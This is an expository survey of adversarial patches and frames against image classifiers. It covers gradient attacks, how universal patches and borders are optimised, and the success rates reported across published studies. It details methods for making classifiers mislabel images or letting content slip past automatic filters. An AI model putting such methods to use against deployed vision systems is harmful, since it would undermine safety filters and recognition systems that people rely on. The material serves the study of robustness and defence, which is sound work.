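# Adversarial patches and frames against image classifiers

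## Image classifiers and the inputs that fool them

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, printed on a sticker or pasted in digitally, whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. An adversarial frame does the same with a thin border, either added around the picture or written over its edge. Both are visible to anyone who looks at the image, whereas the better-known full-image perturbation changes every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice.

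An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most experiments on patches and frames use neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as banana, toaster and maypole.

### From pixels to an answer

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet networks, amounts to 150,528 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes these numbers through a long series of simple operations, whose weights come from training, and ends with one score per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum over all classes k:

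p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k))

The classes compete because they share a denominator. Suppose a network has only three classes and gives a photograph of a tabletop a logit of 5 for banana, 2 for notebook and 0 for toaster. Softmax gives banana about 95%. If something in the picture raises the toaster logit to 9, toaster gets 98% and banana falls below 2%, although the banana logit is still 5. An attacker can therefore change the prediction by adding enough evidence for a wrong class, without erasing the evidence for the right one.

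The attacker uses gradients to find out what to add to the image. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. An algorithm called backpropagation computes, for each weight, how fast the network's error would change if that weight moved a little. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the toaster logit with respect to the image. This gradient has 150,528 entries, one per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the logit rises as that value rises. The attacker raises the values with positive entries and lowers those with negative entries. The gradient is only accurate near the current image, so the attacker takes a small step and recomputes the gradient before taking another.

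Two families of network do most image classification. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, each responding to a local pattern, then applies more filters to the results, and so on through many layers. This produces a coarse grid of features. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the last grid has 7 by 7 positions, each holding 2,048 numbers that describe the part of the image around it. The network averages the grid into a single vector and computes the logits from that vector.

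Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that a transformer, the architecture already standard for text, can classify images very well without a convolutional network. This model, called a vision transformer, cuts the image into squares, typically 16 pixels on a side, and represents each square by a vector called a token. (The transformer literature also calls these squares "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches.) In every layer, each token receives a weighted mix of the others, and the share that one token takes in updating another is called the attention weight. The logits usually come from one extra token that represents no square and collects information from all the others.

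Gradients flow through both designs from the logits back to the pixels, so the same attacks apply to both.

### Small changes to every pixel

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, classified correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make it assign a different label of their choosing. They found such a change for every image they tried. AlexNet labeled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", though the average distortion in that set was only about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

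The direction of the change matters far more than its size. The same researchers added random noise to images of handwritten digits, so strong that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Optimised changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that needs only a linear score, one that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the image has n values, the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of values even though no single value moves by more than ε. With n = 150,528, m = 0.001 and ε = 0.031, the score rises by about 4.7, nearly the whole gap between banana and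 toaster in the example above. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel and shift the score by about 0.01. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. They used it to build an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of each entry of the gradient. On one test with handwritten digits, it made a network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

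The cap ε on the change to any one value is a limit in the L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change. It is usually set to 8/255. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, set the cap at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel images, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. Such thresholds come from earlier work, where they were meant to be small enough that no permitted change would alter the true label.

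"Invisible" here means invisible to people, by convention more than by measurement. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong because simple detection software identifies the altered images almost perfectly.

Attackers today rarely stop at one step within the cap. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for projected gradient descent, which takes a modest step along the sign of the gradient, brings any value beyond ε back within the limit, and repeats. To check whether this search gets stuck in poor solutions, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final errors clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much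 better. This evidence comes from small images and a few networks and doesn't prove the conjecture, but it is why the method became the standard benchmark for full-image perturbations.

### Large changes to a few pixels

With patches and frames, by contrast, the attacker may change only certain pixels but may set them to any value. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) expresses this rule as a mask, a grid the same size as the image with ones where the attacker may draw and zeros elsewhere. For frames, *Sparse-RS* (2020) fixes the mask to the border pixels, which make up 3% to 5% of the image in its experiments, and lets each take any colour.

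In theory, the two budgets are similar. Moving every value by 3% of its range adds up to the same total change as moving 3% of the values across their full range. For a linear score with evenly spread weights, the two would have about the same effect. This comparison somewhat overstates what a patch can do, because a pixel that is already bright can't get much brighter, and it ignores the ways a real network differs from a weighted sum. Still, it makes it less surprising that a few per cent of the pixels could be enough to fool a classifier.

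Definitions of "adversarial example" differ on whether a photograph with a sticker in it counts. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reserves the term for a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation, which excludes patches. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) require only that the input be designed to cause a mistake and still resemble a valid input to a human. A photograph of a tabletop with an odd sticker on it fits this wider definition, which is the one used in the patch literature.

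Attacks on image classifiers moved from invisible to visible over about five years. After 2013, most work concerned imperceptible changes to digital files, until Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues used black and white stickers on stop signs, and Brown, Mané and colleagues presented a sticker that works next to almost any object in *Adversarial Patch*. Żołna, Zając and colleagues used borders in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (2018).

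Part of the motive was practical. Eykholt and colleagues pointed out that a camera may fail to register a very faint change, and that someone who tampers with a road sign can't control the background behind it. Brown and colleagues added that many systems run without a person checking each input, so an attacker may have no reason to hide the change.

### Kinds of attack

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the specific wrong class the attacker chose. For example, the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier label a stop sign as a "Speed Limit 45" sign. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do, as when a person wears printed glasses just to avoid being recognised. The attacker uses gradients to raise the probability of the target class in a targeted attack, or to lower the probability of the true class in an untargeted one.

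Targeted attacks are usually harder, and their success can depend heavily on the target. In experiments by Sharif and colleagues, three people wearing the glasses escaped recognition at least 80% of the time. When they tried to pass for a specific person, they succeeded 88% of the time for one pairing and 16% for another. A success rate, the share of test images on which an attack reaches its goal, therefore means little unless the reader knows the goal. It is also only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Croce and colleagues note that finding the true worst case is computationally intractable in general, so a better attack might succeed where another failed.

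A universal attack is one pattern that works on many images it was not made for. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one faint pattern for each of six networks, changing no value by more than 10 steps out of 255. They added each pattern to 50,000 ImageNet photographs that were not used to make it, and it changed the label on 78% to 94% of them, depending on the network. An image-specific attack needs a separate computation for each photograph, as with the "ostrich" images of Szegedy and colleagues. A sticker meant for the street more or less has to be universal, since whoever prints it does not know what photograph it will appear in.

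Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly, as Żołna and colleagues did with a ResNet-50 that anyone can download. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access, as Sharif and colleagues did when they attacked a commercial face-recognition system. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes two ways to attack a model without its gradients. One is to send the model many slightly different inputs and work from its outputs, for which recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The other is to attack a substitute model and hope that the result also works on the target. It often does, at least in part. The pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for one network, VGG-19, changed the label on more than half of the images in each of the five other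 networks.

White-box access is a generous assumption. Researchers make it on purpose, because it shows how badly a network can fail against the best-informed opponent.

### Salience

In one demonstration by Brown and colleagues, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When their patch was placed beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They reasoned that a photograph may contain several things but only one label counts as correct in training, so the network has to learn to detect the most "salient" item. The patch exploits this by being far more salient than any real object.

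The common remark that the network "looks at" the patch seems to get some support from saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to show which regions of an image mattered to the network's output. Żołna and colleagues drew such maps for a few photographs with adversarial frames, and the highlighted regions lay along the border.

A patch may win simply by adding a large amount to one logit. In the three-class example, toaster won because its logit rose from 0 to 9 while the banana logit stayed the same. If that is all a patch does, calling it more salient to the network than anything else in the picture restates the result without explaining it. Salience can explain the result only if it can be measured separately from the network's final answer.

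## How an adversarial patch is made and how well it works

Brown and colleagues made the toaster patch by optimising its pixel values to maximise the average probability of "toaster" across different photographs and patch positions. The procedure includes no measure of salience.

### Pasting and optimising

The paste operator A(p, x, l, t) takes a patch p, a photograph x, a location l and a transformation t, such as rotation or resizing. It transforms the patch, then pastes it over the photograph at that location. The patch replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the others unchanged. A mask can give the patch any shape.

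The objective is the log-probability of the target class ŷ, averaged over random choices of photograph, transformation and location:

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ], with x ~ X, t ~ T, l ~ L

X is a set of training photographs, T is a range of transformations, and L is a range of locations. The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from", E is the average over all such draws, and arg max gives the patch that makes this average highest.

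The attacker can't compute the average over every combination, so they estimate it from a few at a time. In each round, the attacker takes some photographs, pastes the patch into each at a random place, angle and size, and runs the network. Backpropagation through the network, and then through the resizing and rotation, gives the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the patch's own pixels. The attacker averages these gradients over the photographs, uses the average to change the patch by a small step, and repeats the process. This method, called expectation over transformation, comes from earlier work on 3D-printed objects that fool a classifier from many angles.

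The averaging makes the patch universal, so its effect depends little on its surroundings. Suppose a streak of colour raises the toaster logit in one photograph only because it lines up with the edge of a table. In other photographs it has no effect or lowers the logit, so its gradients cancel over many rounds. A pattern that raises the logit against any background gets gradients in the same direction every time, which strengthens it. Averaging over positions and angles likewise favours patterns that work across them.

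Maximizing the logarithm of the target's probability makes training depend mostly on the photographs that the patch does not yet fool. From the softmax formula, the derivative of log Pr(ŷ) with respect to the target's logit is 1 − Pr(ŷ). This derivative is 0.01 for a photograph that the network already calls a toaster with 99% probability, and 0.99 for one at 1%.

### Known and unseen networks

Brown and colleagues tested patches on five ImageNet networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the single-model test, they made and tested the patch on the same network. In the ensemble test, they optimised one patch against all five networks and averaged its success across them. In the held-out test, they made the patch using four networks and tested it on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places on 400 random test images and counted a success only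 when the network predicted the target class. As a control, they pasted a photograph of a real toaster in the same way, and it did much worse.

Success rates depend heavily on the size of the patch, and Brown and colleagues published theirs only as curves. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, put the white-box result at about 90% success for a patch that covers about 10% of the image. Making an unseen network predict a chosen class, for any photograph and any patch position, is far harder than causing any error on one photograph with the patch in one position. Brown and colleagues noted that the harder attack needs a much larger patch.

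A later measurement agrees with the 10% figure. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, Shao (2023) made a 70-by-70-pixel patch, a tenth of a 224-by-224 image, on one ResNet-50 and tested it on another, separately trained ResNet-50. The patch produced the target class on 89.4% of 1,000 images. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report only 11% targeted success for the original patch method at 64 by 64 pixels. The small difference in area can hardly explain the gap. They list the method as a baseline for their own attack, and baselines often get less tuning.

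For the banana demonstration, Brown and colleagues printed the ensemble patch on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16 classified the scene as a toaster, which shows that the patch still works after being printed and photographed. But VGG16 was one of the five networks used to train the patch, so the demonstration doesn't test whether the patch fools unseen networks. The printed patch also fooled Demitasse, a third-party phone app, but only when it took up a large part of the picture.

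They suggested that the weak result on the app might come from colours that a printer can't reproduce. Shao's tests suggest that blur matters at least as much. Shifting all the patch's colours by the same amount left its success rate at 90.8%, and random colour errors of up to 20% lowered it only to 83.3%. A slight blur, over three-by-three groups of pixels, cut it to 47.8%. A slightly out-of-focus camera may therefore weaken a patch more than a poor printer does, though Shao tested a different patch and network.

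### A patch on 2% of the image

Karmon and colleagues dropped the requirement that a patch work when printed, rotated or resized, to find out how small it could be. They attacked Inception-v3 with a 42-by-42-pixel square on 299-by-299-pixel images, about 2% of the area, and put it near a corner so that it would seldom cover the main object.

They build the altered image x′ with a mask m that marks the square:

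x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

The sign ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry, so x′ equals the photograph outside the square and the attacker's pattern δ inside it. At each step, the attacker computes the gradients of the target's logit and the logit of the class the network currently ranks first, then changes δ to raise the former and lower the latter. Under softmax, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so this directly raises the target's probability relative to that of the top-ranked class. Unlike the gradient of a log-probability, this gradient doesn't shrink as the target's probability approaches 1, and Karmon and colleagues found that the search converged faster. The search stops when the target reaches 90% probability, or after 10,000 steps.

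The first test used a separate patch for each of about 100 random combinations of photograph, target class and corner. The network classified the image as the target class with at least 90% confidence in 79% of the attacks, and at any confidence in 91%. Its answer changed from the original in 98%.

The pixel values in these patches could go below 0 or above 1, outside the range of an image file or a camera, which gave them an advantage that no real sticker has. Karmon and colleagues compared this to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. The earlier estimate of what a few per cent of the pixels can do assumed valid values, so its upper limit does not apply to these patches.

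The image-specific patches were also fragile. When Karmon and colleagues shifted one by a single pixel, the network returned to its original answer with high confidence. A patch also failed when moved to another photograph, unless a wide strip of the original photograph around it was moved too. The patches' effect evidently depended on the exact pixels around them and on their exact position.

To make a universal patch, they drew a random photograph from a set of 100, and a random location, at every step. They did this for 14 target classes, stopping once the target had reached 90% probability 30 times in a row. Then they placed each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. With valid pixel values, the target class came first in 74.1% of cases and the network made some error in 78.9%, so nearly all the errors produced the target class. Without limits on the pixel values, these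 figures were 89% and 100%.

Karmon and colleagues found that the patches with unrestricted values worked at most positions in an image. They tested the patches at every second pixel of the test photographs, and the classifier gave the target class at least 90% confidence at 83% of positions on average. It no longer gave its original answer at 97% of positions. In the bottom right corner, the same patches reached 90% confidence on only 43% of photographs, so that corner may have been an unusually bad place for them.

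### What random training buys and costs

Karmon and colleagues found that patches with unrestricted values made the target class the top prediction in 91% of cases when designed for one photograph, and in 89% when designed for any photograph. Confident success fell much further, from 79% to 43%. How much success drops when a patch must work more generally depends on what else varies, and rotation causes a large drop.

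Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, made patches for 100 target classes on a ResNet-50 and varied the range of angles used in training. A wider range raised the average success over all angles but lowered the peak. They suggest that different parts of a patch compete. A detail that works very well at one angle may interfere at another, so training over many angles would favour details that work moderately well at all of them.

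Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, measured the effect of rotation using a simulated camera and 15 target classes, five each of easy, medium and hard. For the easy and medium targets, patches trained only upright succeeded nearly 100% of the time when upright but failed as soon as they were turned. Training at all rotation angles raised the average success rate across angles from 8% to 81% for the easy targets and from 6% to 49% for the medium ones. Success for the medium targets then stayed between 40% and 80% at every angle. For the hard targets, the success rate never passed 4%.

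When Lennon and colleagues tilted the patch away from the camera, the attack's success rate dropped steeply at about 60 degrees and reached zero by 70 in almost every case, even for patches trained with tilts of up to 60 degrees. A flat square tilted by 60 degrees looks half as wide, so much of its detail is lost.

Fendley and colleagues trained some patches at random places in each photograph, some at the most salient place and some at the least salient, measuring salience by the gradient of the correct class's output. For target classes of medium difficulty, the randomly trained patches succeeded 84% of the time at random places, 90% at the most salient places and 77% at the least salient. Patches trained specifically for the most salient places did no better there, at 89%. They conclude that an attacker may as well train patches at random places.

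The paper's own figures support this less well for the least salient parts of an image. There, patches trained for such locations succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 77% for patches trained at random locations. For the hardest target classes, the rates were 50% and 24%. An attacker who must keep the patch in the background therefore benefits from training it there. The specialised patches did worse elsewhere, succeeding 65% of the time at random locations for target classes of medium difficulty.

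### Size

Fendley and colleagues found that a patch's size affected its success more than its angle or location. Success fell sharply once the patch's sides were less than about 30% as long as the image's, or 9% of its area. Shrinking a patch trained at a large size also reduced its success less than enlarging one trained at a small size, perhaps because a large patch depends less on individual pixels.

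Patches smaller than 30% can also work. Those of Karmon and colleagues had sides only 14% as long as the image's and still produced the target class in 74% of cases, though they only had to work at one size. When the size can vary, a larger patch works better almost regardless of training. Lennon and colleagues found that larger patches outperformed smaller ones even when training had covered both sizes. Shao enlarged a dimmed patch from 70 to 112 pixels a side without retraining, which raised its success rate from 74% to 88%.

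The highest success rates at small sizes come from Kazoom and colleagues, who train a second network to draw the patch and place it where a heatmap marks the image as important. On ResNet-50 they report these rates for the target class:

| Patch side (pixels) | Share of a 224-by-224 image | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 68% |
| 32 | 2% | 94% |
| 64 | 8% | 99.98% |

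The climb between 8 and 16 pixels is steep, but the exact values may be unreliable. For a vision transformer with randomly placed 64-pixel patches, one of the paper's tables gives a targeted success rate of 58% and another gives 98% for what looks like the same test.

### Ready-made patches on other networks

Making a good patch takes thousands of passes through a network, so Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ten ready-made ones in *ImageNet-Patch* to let others test their classifiers quickly. Each patch has a different target class and measures 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image. They optimised every patch against three older convolutional networks together (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), using only 20 photographs. During optimisation, they rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre.

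On 5,000 test images, the patches produced the target class in 26% of cases on AlexNet, 43% on ResNet-18 and 61% on SqueezeNet. On the twelve other networks that the paper lists in detail, the rate was between 0.3% and 10.6%. The patches still reduced accuracy on these networks. GoogLeNet's accuracy, for example, fell from 70% to 47%, though it predicted the target class only 9% of the time. The target class was among GoogLeNet's top five predictions in 33% of cases, so the patch was evidently raising that class's score, but often not enough to make it the top prediction.

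Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, ran the same ten patches on ten classifiers, including two transformers: ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and Swin-Tiny, which computes attention within small windows of the image. They then repeated the test with random noise over the patched images. Seven of the ten networks show the range:

| Network | Helped make the patches | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy with patch | Targeted success | Targeted success with Gaussian noise |
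|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | yes | 67% | 10% | 58% | 78% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 76% | 30% | 46% | 78% |
| AlexNet | yes | 65% | 8% | 26% | 38% |
| VGG-16 | no | 78% | 46% | 12% | 39% |
| ResNet-50 | no | 83% | 61% | 7% | 28% |
| ViT-B/16 | no | 85% | 83% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Swin-Tiny | no | 86% | 84% | 0.7% | 9% |

The effect of noise is surprising, because Shao found that random colour errors confined to the patch weaken it. Noise over the whole picture also damages the real object, and may damage it more than a coarse, high-contrast patch. Kumar and Agarwal give no accuracy for noise without a patch, so we can't tell from their results how much of the lost accuracy is due to the patch. The rise in targeted success is easier to interpret, since noise alone should not push predictions towards the patch's class.

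The two transformers hardly reacted to these ten patches, but all ten came from convolutional networks of 2016 or earlier, so the result doesn't show that the transformers are immune. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches made on convolutional networks transferred to transformers in a task where the attack succeeds if the classifier misses a person. The success rate ranged from 40% to over 99%, depending on how the transformer had been trained. It was 40% for a standard model trained on ImageNet-21k and 66% for its counterpart trained on ImageNet-1k, a much smaller collection of photographs. The contrast with the earlier result may be partly because it is easier to make a classifier miss a person than to make it pick one chosen class out of 1,000.

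Attackers succeed far more often when they can optimise the patch against the network they want to fool. Kazoom and colleagues include the attacked network's output in their training objective, and report 99.98% targeted success on ViT-B/16 with a 64-pixel patch in the position they consider best. *IAP* (2025) reports success rates between 80% and 100% for the 2017 patch method on face-recognition versions of VGG16 and ResNet-50, depending on the person the attack was meant to imitate.

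### Place

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, studied a patch's location separately from its pattern. Their dataset, PatchMap, uses the ten patches of Pintor and colleagues at three sizes (50, 25 and 10 pixels a side). The design is to paste each patch, at each size, at every second pixel position on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and record a ResNet-50's predicted label and confidence each time. An attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label to a photograph that it classifies correctly without a patch.

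A 50-pixel patch targeting "plate" fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of photographs when placed at random, and one targeting "electric guitar" fooled it on 32%. At the best place in each photograph, the rates were 84% and 94%. At 25 pixels, both patches had a success rate of 19% when placed at random, but 79% and 82% at the best place. Even a 10-pixel patch, which covers 0.2% of the image, worked at some position in about 70% of photographs.

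In the best-place figures, a photograph counts as fooled if the patch works at any one position on the grid, and a 50-pixel patch has about 7,700 positions. An attacker would have to query the network thousands of times to find one that works. The study did not include the same search with a plain grey square, so it is unclear how much of the success at 10 pixels comes from the pattern and how much from trying so many positions on photographs that the network only just gets right.

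PatchMap's first release also contains less than 1% of the predictions needed for its full design. Using ten patches, three sizes and 50,000 photographs would take more than ten billion predictions, and Kimhi and colleagues say the release has about 100 million.

The places where a patch did the most damage were mostly on the main object, though much of the object lay outside them. Kimhi and colleagues used this to place patches without access to the attacked network. They ran a segmentation network, which estimates whether each pixel belongs to an object, and put the patch where it covered the most object pixels. Compared with random placement, this raised the success rate of the 50-pixel "plate" patch from 39% to 46% on ResNet-50, from 57% to 63% on ResNet-18, and from 36% to 39% on a ResNet-50 trained to resist full-image perturbations. Part of this gain may come from hiding some of the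 evidence for the right answer, which a sticker with any pattern would do.

Kazoom and colleagues found a far larger effect of placement. Their 32-pixel patches on ResNet-50 reached the target class 94% of the time at the peak of the heatmap, 2% at random places and never in the centre. Their training procedure always puts the patch at that peak, so it may fail elsewhere because it was never trained there. The image-specific patches of Karmon and colleagues similarly failed after a shift of one pixel. Fendley and colleagues trained their patches at random places on the same type of network, and these lost only 13 points between the most and the least salient places for targets of medium difficulty.

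## How an adversarial frame is made and how well it works

In the PatchMap tests, patches did the most damage when they sat on the main object. An adversarial frame sits at the edge, where objects rarely are, and can leave the picture intact. Żołna and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to get a forbidden video past a website's automatic filter without spoiling it for viewers. A border around the outside would not cover part of the video, as a patch would, or slightly degrade all of it, as a full-image perturbation would.

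### One border for a whole dataset

The attack is universal, so every picture gets the same border. For a picture h pixels high and w pixels wide, the number of pixels in a border of width W is

2W(h + w + 2W)

A frame W pixels wide around a w-by-h image consists of two strips of W × (w + 2W) pixels along the top and bottom and two of W × h pixels along the sides. Around a 224-by-224 image, a frame one pixel wide has 900 pixels, about 1.8% of the enlarged 226-by-226 image. A frame four pixels wide has 3,648 pixels, about 6.8% of the enlarged image.

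Training starts from a random number u for each colour value in the border. The sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), turns u into a value between 0 and 1. The optimiser can therefore move u as far as it likes and the border will still contain only valid colours, unlike the unrestricted patches of Karmon and colleagues. In each round, the attacker surrounds 32 training photographs with the current border, runs the network, and changes u to lower the average log-probability of the correct class y:

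minimise over u: average of log Pr(y | x surrounded by σ(u))

Żołna and colleagues trained the frame with five passes through the ImageNet training set and tested it on separate photographs. They did not need to randomly vary its position, angle or size, because the frame is always in the same place.

Unlike the toaster patch's objective, this one pushes the correct class's logit down at each step with strength 1 − Pr(y), and pushes each wrong class's logit up in proportion to its current probability. Photographs that the border already fools therefore have the most influence, and the leading wrong class gets the strongest upward push. If a photograph of a banana currently gets 10% for banana, 60% for notebook and 30% for toaster, the next step pushes notebook up twice as hard as toaster. This may partly explain why the classifier assigns most photographs with a finished border to a single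 class, usually maypole.

### What the border does to accuracy

Without a border, ResNet-50 classified 76.13% of the test photographs correctly. Żołna and colleagues compared the trained border with two controls, one of random colours and one of plain black:

| Width | Border pixels | Share of enlarged picture | Accuracy, trained border | Accuracy, random border | Accuracy, black border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
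| 1 | 900 | 1.8% | 10.53% | 70.13% | 72.99% |
| 2 | 1,808 | 3.5% | 0.44% | 67.63% | 72.90% |
| 3 | 2,724 | 5.1% | 0.11% | 68.36% | 72.39% |
| 4 | 3,648 | 6.8% | 0.10% | 67.25% | 72.34% |

The controls lower accuracy by 3 to 9 percentage points, so nearly all of the damage comes from the trained pattern. The damage can't come from hiding the object, as some of the success of patches might, because the whole photograph is still visible. A network that gave every photograph the same label would also have an accuracy of 0.1%, since the test set has equal numbers of photographs from each of 1,000 classes.

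For the targeted version, Żołna and colleagues trained the border to maximise the score of one randomly chosen class. A border of width 4 made the classifier predict the target class on 99.66% of photographs, averaged over eight targets, and on 99.15% for the worst target. So the attack doesn't depend on an unusually easy class such as maypole. But eight targets is a small sample, and in patch experiments some classes have been far harder to produce than others.

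A one-pixel border and the small universal patch of Karmon and colleagues each cover about 2% of the picture. The patch caused an error on 78.9% of photographs, and the border fooled ResNet-50 on at least 86% of the photographs the network had classified correctly. Żołna and colleagues concluded that their method seems to do better for its size, but warned that the comparison is rough. It is rougher than they suggest, because the patch had to produce a chosen class, attacked a different network and was trained on only 100 photographs, while the border could produce any wrong class and was trained on over a million. We can't tell from these results whether a border is a better shape than a square.

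Żołna and colleagues also attacked a video classifier trained on UCF101, a collection of clips showing 101 human actions. The classifier takes 16 consecutive images at a time, each 112 by 112 pixels, and they added the same border to every image. Accuracy fell from 85.95% to 65.77% at width 1, 22.12% at width 2, 9.45% at width 3 and 2.05% at width 4. Random borders never brought accuracy below 79%.

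The video attack was weaker than the photograph attack when the border took up the same share of the picture. On such small images, a one-pixel border makes up 3.5% of the picture, and the video classifier still got about two thirds of the clips right. A border with the same share cut the photograph classifier's accuracy to 0.44%. This may be because an unchanging border can imitate the colours and textures of an action but not its movement. However, the two classifiers differ in many other ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference is responsible.

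### Whole images added to a video

In video, "frame" also means one still image in the sequence, and a different attack uses the word in that sense. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added a few still images with words such as "thanks for watching" to the end of a clip, and put a faint perturbation on those images alone. One such ending made a network called P3D misclassify 98.4% of clips from the UCF101 collection, compared with 20.7% for a universal perturbation of the original images. The advantage was less reliable against another network, I3D-Inception, which misclassified 69% of UCF101 clips with the added images but only 2% of clips from a second collection.

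Both attacks leave the original material untouched. But Chen and colleagues lengthen the video with extra images that are faintly changed all over, while an adversarial frame adds a border around each image and can use colours of any strength. The success rates Chen and colleagues report therefore don't show how well borders work.

### Fitting the border into a fixed input size

Most modern convolutional networks accept a slightly larger picture, but some classifiers have a fixed input size. Żołna and colleagues tried three ways to keep the picture at 224 by 224 pixels and compared them with simply enlarging it. The table gives ResNet-50's remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

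| Method | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the picture | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Add the border, then shrink everything | 56.12% | 20.00% | 5.32% | 1.19% |
| Shrink the photograph, then add the border | 33.87% | 1.09% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| Overwrite the photograph's edge | 43.78% | 3.20% | 0.33% | 0.12% |

Shrinking the image after adding the border weakens the attack most, because it alters the border itself. When the image goes from 226 to 224 pixels, the new pixels no longer line up with the old ones. With ordinary bilinear resizing, which takes weighted averages of adjacent pixels, the pixels near a corner stay almost unchanged. A quarter of the way along each side, every new pixel is an even blend of two old ones, so fine detail is lost. By the middle of the side, the pattern is sharp again but has moved by one pixel relative to the corner.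 Some patches were similarly sensitive to blur or small shifts.

The 56.12% probably overstates how much protection resizing gives. Żołna and colleagues reused the border they had trained for enlarged pictures, so its training never included the shrinking step. An attacker who expects this step can train the border with it, because gradients pass through resizing, as they did for the toaster patch. The figures for overwriting the edge have the same weakness, since that test reused the border trained for shrunken photographs. At width 4 these differences hardly matter, because the network's accuracy is below 1.2% with every method.

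### Frames on other networks

Alrasheedi and Zhong (2023), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary*, tested visible frames on six convolutional networks and a vision transformer to compare them with their own attack, which makes faint changes near the edge. They replaced the outer five pixels of each photograph with a border optimised for that photograph alone, and counted any wrong answer as a success. They also tested a 50-by-50-pixel patch in the top left corner.

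On the convolutional networks, retrained to distinguish only ten ImageNet classes, the frame succeeded on 85% to 99.7% of photographs and the patch on 64% to 88%. On the transformer, the frame succeeded on 99% and the patch on 90% with the same ten classes, rising to 99.9% and 99% with 200 classes.

The frame did at least as well as the patch on every network, but it had more pixels, about 4,400 to the patch's 2,500. Both attacks ran for only 50 small steps from a random start, too few to move a colour value across its full range, so a longer search might have improved either result. Alrasheedi and Zhong conclude that transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks. Their frame results support this only weakly, since the frame did slightly better on ResNet-50 (99.7%) than on the transformer with the same ten classes (99%).

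### Why the edge can matter

One possible explanation is how convolutional networks handle the edge of a picture. A three-by-three filter computes its output from a pixel and its eight neighbours. At the edge some neighbours are missing, so most networks add a ring of zeros around the picture and around the grid of features at each later layer. This zero padding creates an artificial edge in the same place in every picture, and a network can learn to detect it.

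Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, showed that networks trained only to name objects also carry information about position. They froze such networks and trained a small extra layer to predict each point's horizontal position from the networks' features. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the extra layer was given just the raw picture. An entirely black picture still gave 0.75 with VGG16, so the position information does not come from what the picture shows.

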